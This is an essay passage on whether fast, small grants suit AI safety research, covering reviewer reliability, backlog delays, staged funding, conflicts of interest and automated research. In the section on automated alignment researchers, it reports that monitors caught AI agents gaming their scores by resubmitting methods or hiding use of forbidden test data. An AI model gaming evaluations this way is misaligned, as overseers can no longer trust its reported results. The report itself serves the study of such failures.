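Nobody knows H for AI safety, and it probably varies widely between projects. A saliva test was most useful while swabs were scarce, whereas a vaccine against future coronaviruses could wait longer. Similarly, a study of one AI model may lose most of its value when the company replaces that model, while a mathematical result about how AI systems learn could stay useful for decades. Some work might even gain from waiting, if better tools make it cheaper. Other work is worth almost nothing if it misses a deadline, so its value doesn't halve at a steady rate.

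D should also count only actual delays to the work. A slow funder causes little delay for a laboratory that can start on its own reserves, and a fund that decides in two days but pays two months later saves its recipients very little time.

### What slower review buys

Reviewers disagree a lot, even when they have plenty of time. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from who reviewed them, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several earlier estimates of about 0.2, but also describes two studies that found more agreement.

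Averaging several reviews makes the score more reliable, but each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has 0.50, and it takes nine to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that their four funders would need between 8 and about 14 reviewers per application to reach that level. An NIH simulation described in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* put the ideal number at four, and even that would be hard to arrange across the whole agency. The statistical reason, according to *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, is that a funder needs about four times as many reviewers to halve the margin of error in an average score.

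If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, the chosen projects' advantage over the average application grows with the square root of the scores' reliability. Three reviewers would then achieve about 82 per cent of the advantage that nine would. The gap in total value would be smaller, because an average project is presumably worth something. So q would be at least 82 per cent, which is close to the break-even value for a 200-day wait if H is 24 months. But nine people can read an application in the same week as three, so a fund that can find nine reviewers doesn't have to choose between accuracy and speed.

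It is less clear that spending longer on each review helps. In the Norwegian data, reviewers required to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6 per cent less than ordinary panel members. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers. They may have noticed real problems that others missed, or received the hardest applications. Panel meetings are a major reason for long waits. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) says that discussion makes the members of one panel agree more with each other but makes different panels agree less.

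A Dutch experiment tested whether reviewers need the full proposal. In *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024) studied the first round of a competition for awards of €800,000 in the social sciences and humanities. The Dutch Research Council recruited a second set of panellists, whose scores did not affect the awards. Half saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The researchers then checked how often these panellists ranked pairs of applications in the same order as the regular panellists, who had read everything. The rate was 58.9 per cent for those with the full text and 55.2 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

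This supports using a short form for initial screening, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the full text, and it measured agreement rather than the quality of the choices. Every reviewer also received a CV, so a fund that wants to back people without a track record can't rely on the result.

### Whether the scores predict results

Agreement is useful only if reviewers agree on the right projects. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an analysis of over 130,000 NIH grants in which scores one standard deviation worse were associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. Suppose citations were a fair measure of value and hasty review made a funder's choices worse by that much, so that q was 85 per cent. The two-day funder would still narrowly beat the 200-day one with H at 24 months, but would lose to it with H at 60. It would lose to an eight-week funder in both cases.

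*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in that data with scores in the best 20 per cent, the range in which NIH usually has to choose. Scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A grant with above-average citations had a better score than one with below-average citations only 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

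To reconcile the two findings, Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be able to recognise the best 2 per cent and the clearly weak applications, but not to rank those in between. Fast Grants funded about 4 per cent of its applications, so if its reviewers were like NIH's, some of their choices would have been close to arbitrary, and more time would have changed which projects won without making the winners much better. This gives some support to the founders' belief that longer review would have improved few decisions, though they also wrote for a16z that they wouldn't recommend deciding within 48 hours in all circumstances.

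The scores may be more useful than the 1 per cent figure suggests. In the same data, grants had 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point their scores were worse. Ten points therefore meant 96 fewer citations, a large difference when half the grants had fewer than 128. Scores can be a poor guide to any one project and still help a funder that chooses hundreds. But Fang and colleagues warned that newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations, which could explain part of the link.

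They proposed that reviewers identify the top 20 per cent and leave the rest to a lottery or to the agency's priorities. That would save much of the effort spent on fine distinctions. But citations are a crude measure of the value of research, and none of these studies tested review as quick as that at Fast Grants, which took a few minutes per application.

### Applicants' time

The model leaves out the hours that applicants spend, most of which go into proposals that fail. Fast Grants took about 12 hours of applicants' time for every project it funded. RADx Tech, NIH's programme for COVID-19 tests, received 703 applications that took an average of 53 hours each, or about 37,000 hours in total and 620 per funded project.

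A grant that pays one person for two years funds about 4,000 hours of work. Relative to that, 620 hours is a loss of about 15 per cent, and 12 hours is 0.3 per cent. Tessier and colleagues calculated that RADx Tech's form still saved applicants between 23 and 34 person-years compared with normal small-business applications. A survey cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues found that principal investigators spend 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If one in five succeeded, that would be 580 hours per award.

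These comparisons are rough. The Fast Grants figure assumes the form took the intended half hour. The 53 hours comes from applicants' own estimates and doesn't include the two weeks that the best teams then spent improving their plans with NIH's specialists. Companies also needed much of that planning to make a test, so not all of the time was lost. Simsek and colleagues point out that writing a proposal can improve the research even if nobody funds it.

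A short form also attracts more people. A half-hour application would take applicants more time in total than a 53-hour one only if it drew more than 100 times as many of them. But every extra application adds to the reviewers' work.

### How a backlog grows

Under Little's law, the average wait in a queue equals the average number of people or things in it divided by the rate at which they pass through. *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* uses the example of a supermarket that starts and ends the day empty. If 100 customers arrive each hour and there are 50 in the shop on average, the average visit lasts half an hour.

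The wait for a grant decision is the number of undecided applications divided by the number the fund decides per month. If a fund receives and decides 100 applications a month and always has 100 waiting, applicants wait a month. If applications then double and the fund hires nobody, the queue grows by 100 a month and reaches 700 after six months. The next applicant will wait seven months if the fund takes applications in order, even though the reviewers are working as fast as before.

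Careful review can also create a backlog, because each extra hour spent on one application delays the ones behind it. Suppose the fund receives 100 applications a month and its reviewers have 200 hours to assess them. They can decide all 100 if they spend two hours on each, but only about 67 if they spend three, so a third of each month's applications joins the backlog.

A quick first look can prevent this. With 200 applications a month, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each and another three hours on each of the best 40. That takes 170 hours, so the fund could handle twice as many applications with the same staff and still give the strongest ones more attention than before. But some good projects will be rejected after the 15-minute look.

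Much of the delay at NIH comes instead from waiting for the panel and the council to meet. NIH could shorten that wait by holding meetings more often, without asking anyone to read faster. The public would then get the projects sooner, and q would stay at about 1.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula works badly if some projects do harm. Suppose a hasty funder supports 100 projects, and 98 do one unit of good each while the other two do 20 units of harm each, for a total of 58. A slow funder that catches both harmful projects and replaces them with ordinary ones gets 83 after a 200-day delay, if H is 24 months. A few dangerous projects can outweigh all the benefits of speed. A fund can approve the 98 quickly and hold back the few that worry a specialist, so it doesn't need to review every project slowly.

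The model also omits what the recipient could lose. A researcher who leaves a secure job for a project that a more careful reviewer would have rejected may lose far more than the fund does, so a few weeks of proper checking could be worth the wait for her. But if she has another offer that expires on Friday, a decision on Monday comes too late to be useful, even if it is correct.

When a fund's budget is fixed, weak early choices also use up money that better projects could have had. Suppose a fund can afford 20 grants and receives 100 applications in each of two months. It can fund the best fifth of the first month's applications, or wait and fund the best tenth of all 200. With H at 24 months, the early projects lose only 3 per cent of their value during the wait, but with H at 6 months they lose 11 per cent. Even with H at 6 months, a five-day pause would reduce their value by only about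 2 per cent and give reviewers time to learn what a typical application looks like.

### A small grant first

A fund can decide quickly and still limit its mistakes by making a small first grant and reviewing the results before paying the rest. Suppose a fund has $10 million and each project costs $200,000, so it can support 50 projects if it pays for them in full at the start. With a quick review, one in five of the projects it funds is promising, for a total of 10. With a careful review lasting 200 days, three in ten are promising, for a total of 15.

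Suppose each fund pays $40,000 first and the other $160,000 only if the project passes a later review. Eight in ten of the promising projects pass, as do one in ten of the others. For every 100 first grants, the quick fund continues to support 16 promising projects and 8 others, at a total cost of $7.84 million. With $10 million, it can make about 127 first grants and fund about 20 of the promising projects in full.

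| | Full payment at the start | Small first grant |
|---|---|---|
| Promising projects paid in full, quick review | 10 | 20 |
| Promising projects paid in full, careful review | 15 | 27 |
| Quick fund's result as a share of the careful fund's | 67% | 76% |
| Quick fund does better if H is below | 11 months | 17 months |

Paying grants in stages doubles what the quick fund achieves and puts it ahead of a careful fund that pays everything at the start, whatever the value of H. If both funds pay in stages, the careful one still finishes a greater number of promising projects, but the gap is smaller because the later review corrects some of the quick fund's errors.

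The example assumes there are enough good applicants for 127 first grants and that $40,000 is enough to show whether a project is promising. A laboratory testing a chemical may know in weeks, but a mathematician might have no results for a year. If the later reviewers can't tell which projects are promising and approve half of them all, the quick fund finishes only 8 promising projects, fewer than if it had paid in full at the start.

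RADx Tech similarly divided its support into two packages of work. Tessier and colleagues report that its panel asked in advance whether the first would produce enough evidence to justify the second. Very advanced projects could go straight to the second package and avoid an unnecessary review.

Small first grants suit people who already have a salary. Few would leave a permanent job for $40,000 and the chance of more in a few months. A fund could promise $20,000 to everyone whose project it stops, to give them time to find other work. In the example, the quick fund would then get 17 promising projects instead of 20, still well above the 10 it would get by paying in full at the start.

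## Which conditions behind Fast Grants hold for AI safety

Fast Grants could decide quickly partly because it relied on existing institutions. Scientists already had laboratories, universities had payroll offices, ethics boards reviewed the trials, and larger funders could take over projects that succeeded. An AI safety fund that aims for the same speed needs to know which of these it can also rely on.

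### A short window for useful work

A COVID-19 test was worth far more in the summer of 2020 than two years later. Whether delay matters as much for AI safety research depends on how fast AI improves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a grantmaker recruiting for Coefficient Giving wrote that many employees of the leading AI companies expect AI systems to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. Other researchers think this is decades away. If the employees are right, a project that reports in 2029 may come too late to affect the systems that matter most, whereas on the longer forecasts a six-month wait would do most projects little harm.

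Some deadlines don't depend on the forecast. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post urging donors to spend sooner, argued that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. The US midterm elections were a few months away, the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI, and what happened in 2026 would shape what candidates ran on in 2028. The post's writer wanted money for public campaigns and so had a reason to stress urgency, but the election dates are fixed.

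Security work can be even more urgent. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Anyone seeking money to help repair those flaws needed it within days.

AI safety partly meets this condition. Researchers have little time to test and repair systems already in use or to finish work tied to a political date, but nobody knows how long they have for basic theory.

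### People who lack only money

Fast Grants mostly paid scientists who already had a laboratory and a project. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a new and very small AI safety fund, found fewer such applicants in its first round in 2026. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and help people notice its flaws. The fund's sole manager, an alignment researcher, reported in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that the fund received over 100 applications. On first reading, about 10 per cent looked very promising, 15 per cent promising and 75 per cent not promising.

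Many applicants proposed to show that current AI models resist correction, work the manager considers easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work, a mathematical definition of corrigibility, or research on whether corrigibility training might harm the AI system itself. By contrast, Patrick Collison thought even the median application to Fast Grants was very strong.

Coefficient Giving has had a similar experience with much larger projects. Its grantmaker wrote that the foundation hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it wants to fill, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Its staff now spend more time looking for people to found organisations to fill these gaps, and they closed a call for proposals to make time for this.

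A commenter on the post, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, disagreed that opportunities were hard to find and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. They include METR, which tests AI models, and MATS, which trains researchers. Those organisations have staff and plans, so money may well be what they lack, but they need far more than a rapid grant provides. BlueDot Impact, by contrast, found dozens of people whose projects needed only a few hundred dollars, mostly for computing. AI safety therefore partly meets the condition. It has good candidates for very small and very large grants, but it is less clear how many there are for grants in between.

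### Reviewers who can recognise good work quickly

The 20 biologists who reviewed for Fast Grants had a few minutes for each application. The corrigibility fund's manager ran something close to a test of how well a specialist does at that pace. After rating the fund's applications, the manager had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, separately assess 93 of them using a draft of the fund's criteria. The two disagreed about whether the applicant was promising in 21 per cent of cases, and the manager looked at those again.

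The manager usually ended up agreeing with Claude. These changes of mind moved about 9 per cent of all applicants from promising to not promising, and 4 per cent the other way. Since only a quarter had looked promising at first, the manager changed the verdict on more than a third of those applicants, but on only about one in twenty of the rest. Specialists reading quickly seem to be good at spotting weak applications and much less good at spotting strong ones, as the FTX Future Fund also found.

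The second opinion could have been wrong too, and Claude could see some of the manager's email replies to applicants. The manager also pointed out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched the first ratings more often than Claude did. Still, the exercise took only about 13 hours, or a little over eight minutes per application, which is little time for catching that many doubtful favourites.

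AI safety partly meets the condition that specialists can judge proposals quickly. They can do this for an experiment with an accepted measure of success, but not for a new theory of what safety requires. Reviewers disagree in other fields too, but biologists in 2020 at least agreed on what a working COVID-19 test would do. The corrigibility manager wrote that, roughly speaking, nobody, "including me", understands corrigibility.

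### Money as the main shortage

Fast Grants committed all its money within a week of opening. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, was shorter of staff than of money, according to its grantmaker. It expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donors alone. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The foundation had just extended its hiring deadline because too few people had applied.

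The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, add up to about $550 million in grants from the main funders in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These funders have around 110 staff to handle the money, so each would handle more than $16 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. The totals are rough and include some money twice because the funders give to one another.

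The commenter who named the five organisations found the shortage of grantmakers puzzling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, using common-sense judgements about which groups are good and short of money. The commenter reasoned that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

Coefficient Giving's grantmaker replied that good groups can have unfilled budgets because they want more varied donors, would spend the extra money on less valuable work, or are waiting for overworked staff to consider them. The new employees would spend most of their time planning and finding founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

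That reply is convincing about large grants but less relevant to small ones. According to the bulletin, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than the 226 listed for Coefficient Giving. It did so with about 1.5 per cent of the money and one member of staff, because donors and regrantors chose most of the grants.

Small applicants can also still face a shortage of money. Applicants to the corrigibility fund asked for more than $2.4 million in total, and the fund planned to give between $50,000 and $150,000. At the median request of $25,000, $150,000 would fund six applicants.

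Other researchers need things that grants can't buy. Thinking Machines Lab offers computing credits for work on models that anyone can download, but a researcher who wants to study how a company's unreleased model works internally needs the company's permission. AI safety as a whole does not meet this condition, although money is still the main obstacle for many individual researchers.

### Other bodies that check for harm

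In 2020, ethics boards and laboratory safety committees checked work that Fast Grants had approved in minutes. An AI safety project may consist of one person training a model on rented computers. Such a project involves no patients or viruses, so those boards usually have nothing to examine, and the funder may be the only outsider who considers the risks before the work begins.

One risk is that a safety project also makes AI more capable. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The corrigibility fund's manager is very averse to paying for capabilities research, and moderately averse to paying for research that a company like Anthropic would eagerly hire someone to do. The manager contrasted this with another researcher's view that some gain in capabilities isn't a reason to reject a project, since rejecting every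 such project would rule out all good alignment work.

The second researcher has a point about strict rules, since almost any research that helps people understand AI systems better could also help somebody build them. But the manager's question about whether a company would pay for the work is useful even if the danger is small. If a company would pay anyway, the grant probably adds little safety, and a small fund has better uses for its money.

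The manager acknowledged that success in making AI corrigible could strengthen dictatorships, because a system that accepts correction will also accept it from a bad ruler. It could also make it easier for people to mistreat AI systems, if those systems turn out to deserve moral consideration.

Slower review won't always catch such problems. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post wrote that the foundation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong. The foundation was large and had its own research staff. If the grant did harm by helping a company that went on to lead the race to build advanced AI, a few more weeks of review might not have revealed the danger.

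The other risk is that a project spreads dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges this in its list of research ideas. The skills that let a model find and repair a security flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so the lab suggests training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much this helps defenders and attackers. It also wants better ways to filter hazardous material out of training data, and safeguards that survive attempts to remove them.

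These projects are worthwhile, but the first might create a better hacking tool, the second needs a labelled collection of hazardous material, and the third may yield instructions for removing safeguards. A researcher who releases an altered model for anyone to download can't recall it.

A fund can often spot these risks quickly because they depend on what a project will produce, which a reviewer can see without judging the quality of the science. Before paying, the fund could ask every applicant what they plan to release and agree on limits with the few whose answers are worrying. But it has to organise this itself, so AI safety does not meet the condition.

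### Somewhere to employ people and hold the money

Fast Grants could send money to a university that already employed the scientist. Many AI safety applicants have no such employer. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Clark describes applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund without one. She couldn't tell at first whether Manifund would act as her fiscal sponsor or only as a place to raise money, and after days of confusion she decided to set up a company instead.

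The fund required companies to have a bank account. An online bank turned Clark down, probably because her company was days old and her co-founder's credit score had raised concerns. She then went to a local bank and was still waiting for the account when she wrote the essay, so she could not have received the money even if the fund had answered within 48 hours. She had also spent hours on the form for charities before discovering that companies needed a different one. Clark was promoting her own system for evaluating grants and wrote the essay with an AI model's help, but the problems she describes are ordinary for a new company.

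AI safety partly meets the condition that grantees already have an institution behind them. Academics and the staff of established charities are in much the same position as the scientists Fast Grants funded in 2020, but independent researchers are not. Manifund now provides fiscal sponsorship and payments for other people's programmes, including a $1 million round in 2026. A sponsor handles the banking but does not usually provide a laboratory, colleagues or a job when the grant ends.

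### Later funders to continue what succeeds

NIH and other public agencies took over some of the work that Fast Grants had started. AI safety now has several funders that could do the same. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker listed renewals among its main kinds of grant, focusing especially on expanding the best performers quickly. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, but did not say in the announcement how much would go to grants.

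Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly three quarters of the money in the bulletin's 2025 estimates and more than half of what the bulletin expected in 2026. A successful project that doesn't fit its priorities has far fewer funders to turn to. Even projects that do fit may have to wait. The foundation's grantmaker admitted that some grantees were in a queue for renewal and that staff had no time to consider them soon. A researcher living on a six-month grant could run out of money while waiting.

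AI safety nevertheless meets this condition, probably better than COVID-19 research did. More money is available for the next stage than Fast Grants' recipients could have expected, and a rapid fund can reduce the risk of a funding gap by contacting likely next funders before its grant ends.

### Sincere applications, and few enough to read

Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week in 2020, when a person had to write each one. AI models can now write a plausible proposal in minutes. NIH (2025) found evidence that AI tools had allowed some principal investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. In September 2025 it began limiting each investigator to six applications a year and stopped considering applications that AI had substantially written. NIH said that relatively few scientists had been submitting more than six a year, so the limit mainly protects reviewers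 from extreme cases.

Total applications to other funders have risen much more, though the cause is less certain. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. Its budget was also smaller than in the previous round, and it expected to fund about 5 per cent of applications, down from nearly 9 per cent.

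Mari Moora, a former member of one of the council's panels, blamed AI for much of the rise and had found references to papers that don't exist. But she recognised AI-written proposals partly because they were dull and unoriginal, and people write proposals like that too. The council had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorates to anyone up to ten years past.

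US officials have noticed something similar when they ask companies for information or bids. One Department of Transportation adviser said a request that used to bring about 10 responses now brings 500, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. This is one official's impression of a different kind of application, but a chatbot could fill in a rapid fund's half-hour form at least as easily.

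Reviewers can also infer less from good writing than they used to. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026) examines successful and unsuccessful proposals from two large American universities. At NIH, proposals with heavy AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with little, even when the researchers compared proposals from the same scientist. They found no clear difference at the National Science Foundation. The study can't show whether AI improved the NIH proposals or only made them look better.

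The corrigibility fund's manager counts obviously AI-written text against an applicant. Such writing may only mean that the applicant is busy or not fluent in English, but it may also mean that they lack motivation, can't see how bad the text is, or have told an AI agent to find money. The manager regretted that this penalises brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing proposal.

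Publishing the criteria made another problem worse, because applicants could have an AI model insert references to the manager's own work. The manager looked closely at what applicants had done before the fund existed and held video calls with a few finalists. These checks work, but they take time and favour people with a track record.

Funders could also use AI to read applications. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses it to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, which people then check quickly, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that in a British cybersecurity call, AI had rejected half the proposals before anyone read them. Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess every application (*Grant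 proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The reassessment will probably take the organisers more time than the AI saved.

UKRI, which funded the call, is more cautious in its own plans. From October 2026 it is trying initial checks by staff, interviews for riskier awards, and wider use of review by fellow applicants. It will first test AI on old applications and compare the results with the decisions people made.

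AI screening could work badly for a fund that wants unusual ideas. Moora warned that it is limited to what the model has learned and may mark down original proposals. Human reviewers can make a similar mistake. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compared a project on a widely used English-language news system with one on a language few people speak. A panel will call the first more feasible because it has data and early results. If panels keep choosing on that basis, the second subject will stay neglected. The same could happen to young areas of AI safety, which have few accepted measures or datasets.

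Open calls in AI safety do not meet this condition, but a fund like BlueDot's, which mostly pays people it has taught, can. Fast Grants also restricted who could apply, and such rules are more useful now that filling in a short form takes an applicant almost no effort.

### Funders, reviewers and grantees who know one another

Limiting applications to familiar people makes conflicts of interest more likely. Fast Grants had conflicts too, including an award to its co-founder Patrick Hsu, but it drew its reviewers from all of biomedicine. In AI safety, the same people often give money, receive it and judge each other's work. Long-Term Future Fund (2023) listed a chair who also worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The funders of the newer Lightcone Commons include Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, and three of Manifund's regrantors were the first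 reviewers for the $1 million round.

Some of this overlap is useful. The corrigibility fund's manager wrote that a funder can often learn more from who the applicant is than from the application, but admitted that relying on this gives well-known people too much money and makes the field insular.

The overlap also makes the number of funders misleading. Three funds may support a project based on the opinions of the same two or three people, so their support doesn't amount to three independent reviews. If those people are wrong about a research approach, all the funds will make the same mistake.

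The OpenAI Foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so even if it funds excellent research, it could find it awkward to support work that might lower the stake's value. Researchers who want to criticise the company may not apply at all.

Public disclosure is an easy but partial remedy. On Manifund, a donor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure stated that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Another supporter gave Lightcone $25,000 from a regranting budget and said he hadn't meant the budget for this kind of work. Readers can judge both gifts, but they couldn't judge the decisions of the FTX Future Fund's private regrantors or Fast Grants' anonymous reviewers in the same way. Disclosure doesn't stop bad grants, though, and few people will publicly criticise someone who may decide their next grant application.

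A fund can also ask reviewers with conflicts to step aside, and this need not take long. If each reviewer has a conflict with three in ten applicants, three reviewers chosen at random would all be free of conflicts only about a third of the time, but the fund would need to approach only four or five people on average to find three who were. Recusal is harder in a specialty with a dozen experts who all work together. There, a fund could ask someone from a neighbouring field to make the final decision, while the experts give advice and disclose their ties.

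### Automated research and the case for speed

The best new argument for rapid grants is that AI systems can now turn computing credits into research results within days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI models, such as deceiving users, flattering them and leaking private information. The work came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley.

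For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on several public tests, and the agents shared their results and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

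The best method for each fault also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

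Chen and colleagues warned that the comparison was not fair. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. In some of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, or hid its use of forbidden test data.

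Cost matters most for rapid grants. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960. If a graphics processor rents for $4 an hour, training 150 models for half an hour each adds $300. A whole search might cost around $1,300 before scoring, well within BlueDot's $10,000 limit. A fund that takes eight weeks to approve a two-day project of that size is too slow.

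The argument is weaker for research whose results are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which public tests already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that much alignment research has no such test, and that automated work may contain serious errors that both people and AI systems miss. Developers could then be confident that a dangerous system is safe. A fund that paid for a thousand automated studies would also need experts to check them, and AI safety already has too few experts.

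Supporters of speed can answer that cheap research makes checking cheaper too. A fund could pay a second team to look for flaws in every promising result, and a small, quick grant would suit that work. This would work for a method that the team can rerun on new tests, but it would help much less with a theoretical argument whose mistake no one knows how to look for.

Anthropic can also run this kind of search on its own. Its researchers used another Claude model to help train an early version of Opus 4.8, which few outsiders could have done. Outside grants would add most for work that a company has little reason to pursue, such as independent checks of its claims.

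### The case for larger and longer support

The people needed to design new tests and judge uncertain results take years to train, and a series of short grants is a poor way to keep them. The corrigibility manager thought that moving someone permanently from capabilities research into alignment could be worth far more than the project the first $25,000 paid for. But the manager also observed that most people don't change careers easily, and that those who do often drift away. A grant lasting several years gives them more reason to stay.

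New organisations also need patience, since a faster application form would not shorten the search for a founder. It would not help a neglected subject of the kind Trattner and LaRosa describe either, where researchers may spend the first year creating the data and partnerships they need.

But slow funding has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. Coefficient Giving's own grantmaker described money going unspent for a year for lack of someone to spend it, and good groups waiting for attention. A fund can also provide long-term support without a slow initial decision, by making a small first grant within a week and deciding whether to commit to three years while the work is under way.

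On balance, rapid grants fit small, checkable projects by people who already have an income and whose work a reviewer knows. The best examples are paying for computing, repeating published experiments, and urgently testing systems in use. Rapid grants are least suited to projects that create a new institution, develop theory that few people can judge, or could release something dangerous.

| Condition in 2020 | AI safety in late 2026 | Fits rapid grants best | Fits rapid grants worst |
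|---|---|---|---|
| Short window for useful work | Partly met | Testing and repairing systems in use; work with a political deadline | Theory that will stay useful for decades |
| Qualified people who lacked only money | Partly met | Projects under way that need computing | Organisations that still need a founder |
| Reviewers who could recognise good work quickly | Partly met | Experiments with an accepted measure of success | Philosophy and new theories of alignment |
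| Money as the main shortage | Not met | Small requests from individuals | Research that needs inside access to a company's models |
| Other bodies that checked for harm | Not met | Repeating published safety tests | Hacking skills, hazardous data and the removal of safeguards |
| Universities to employ people and hold funds | Partly met | Students, academics and charity staff | People who must leave a job or set up a company first |
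| Later funders to continue what succeeded | Met | First results in areas that large funders support | Work outside Coefficient Giving's priorities |
| Sincere applications, few enough to read | Not met | Applicants the fund has taught or worked with | Open calls to strangers with a very short form |
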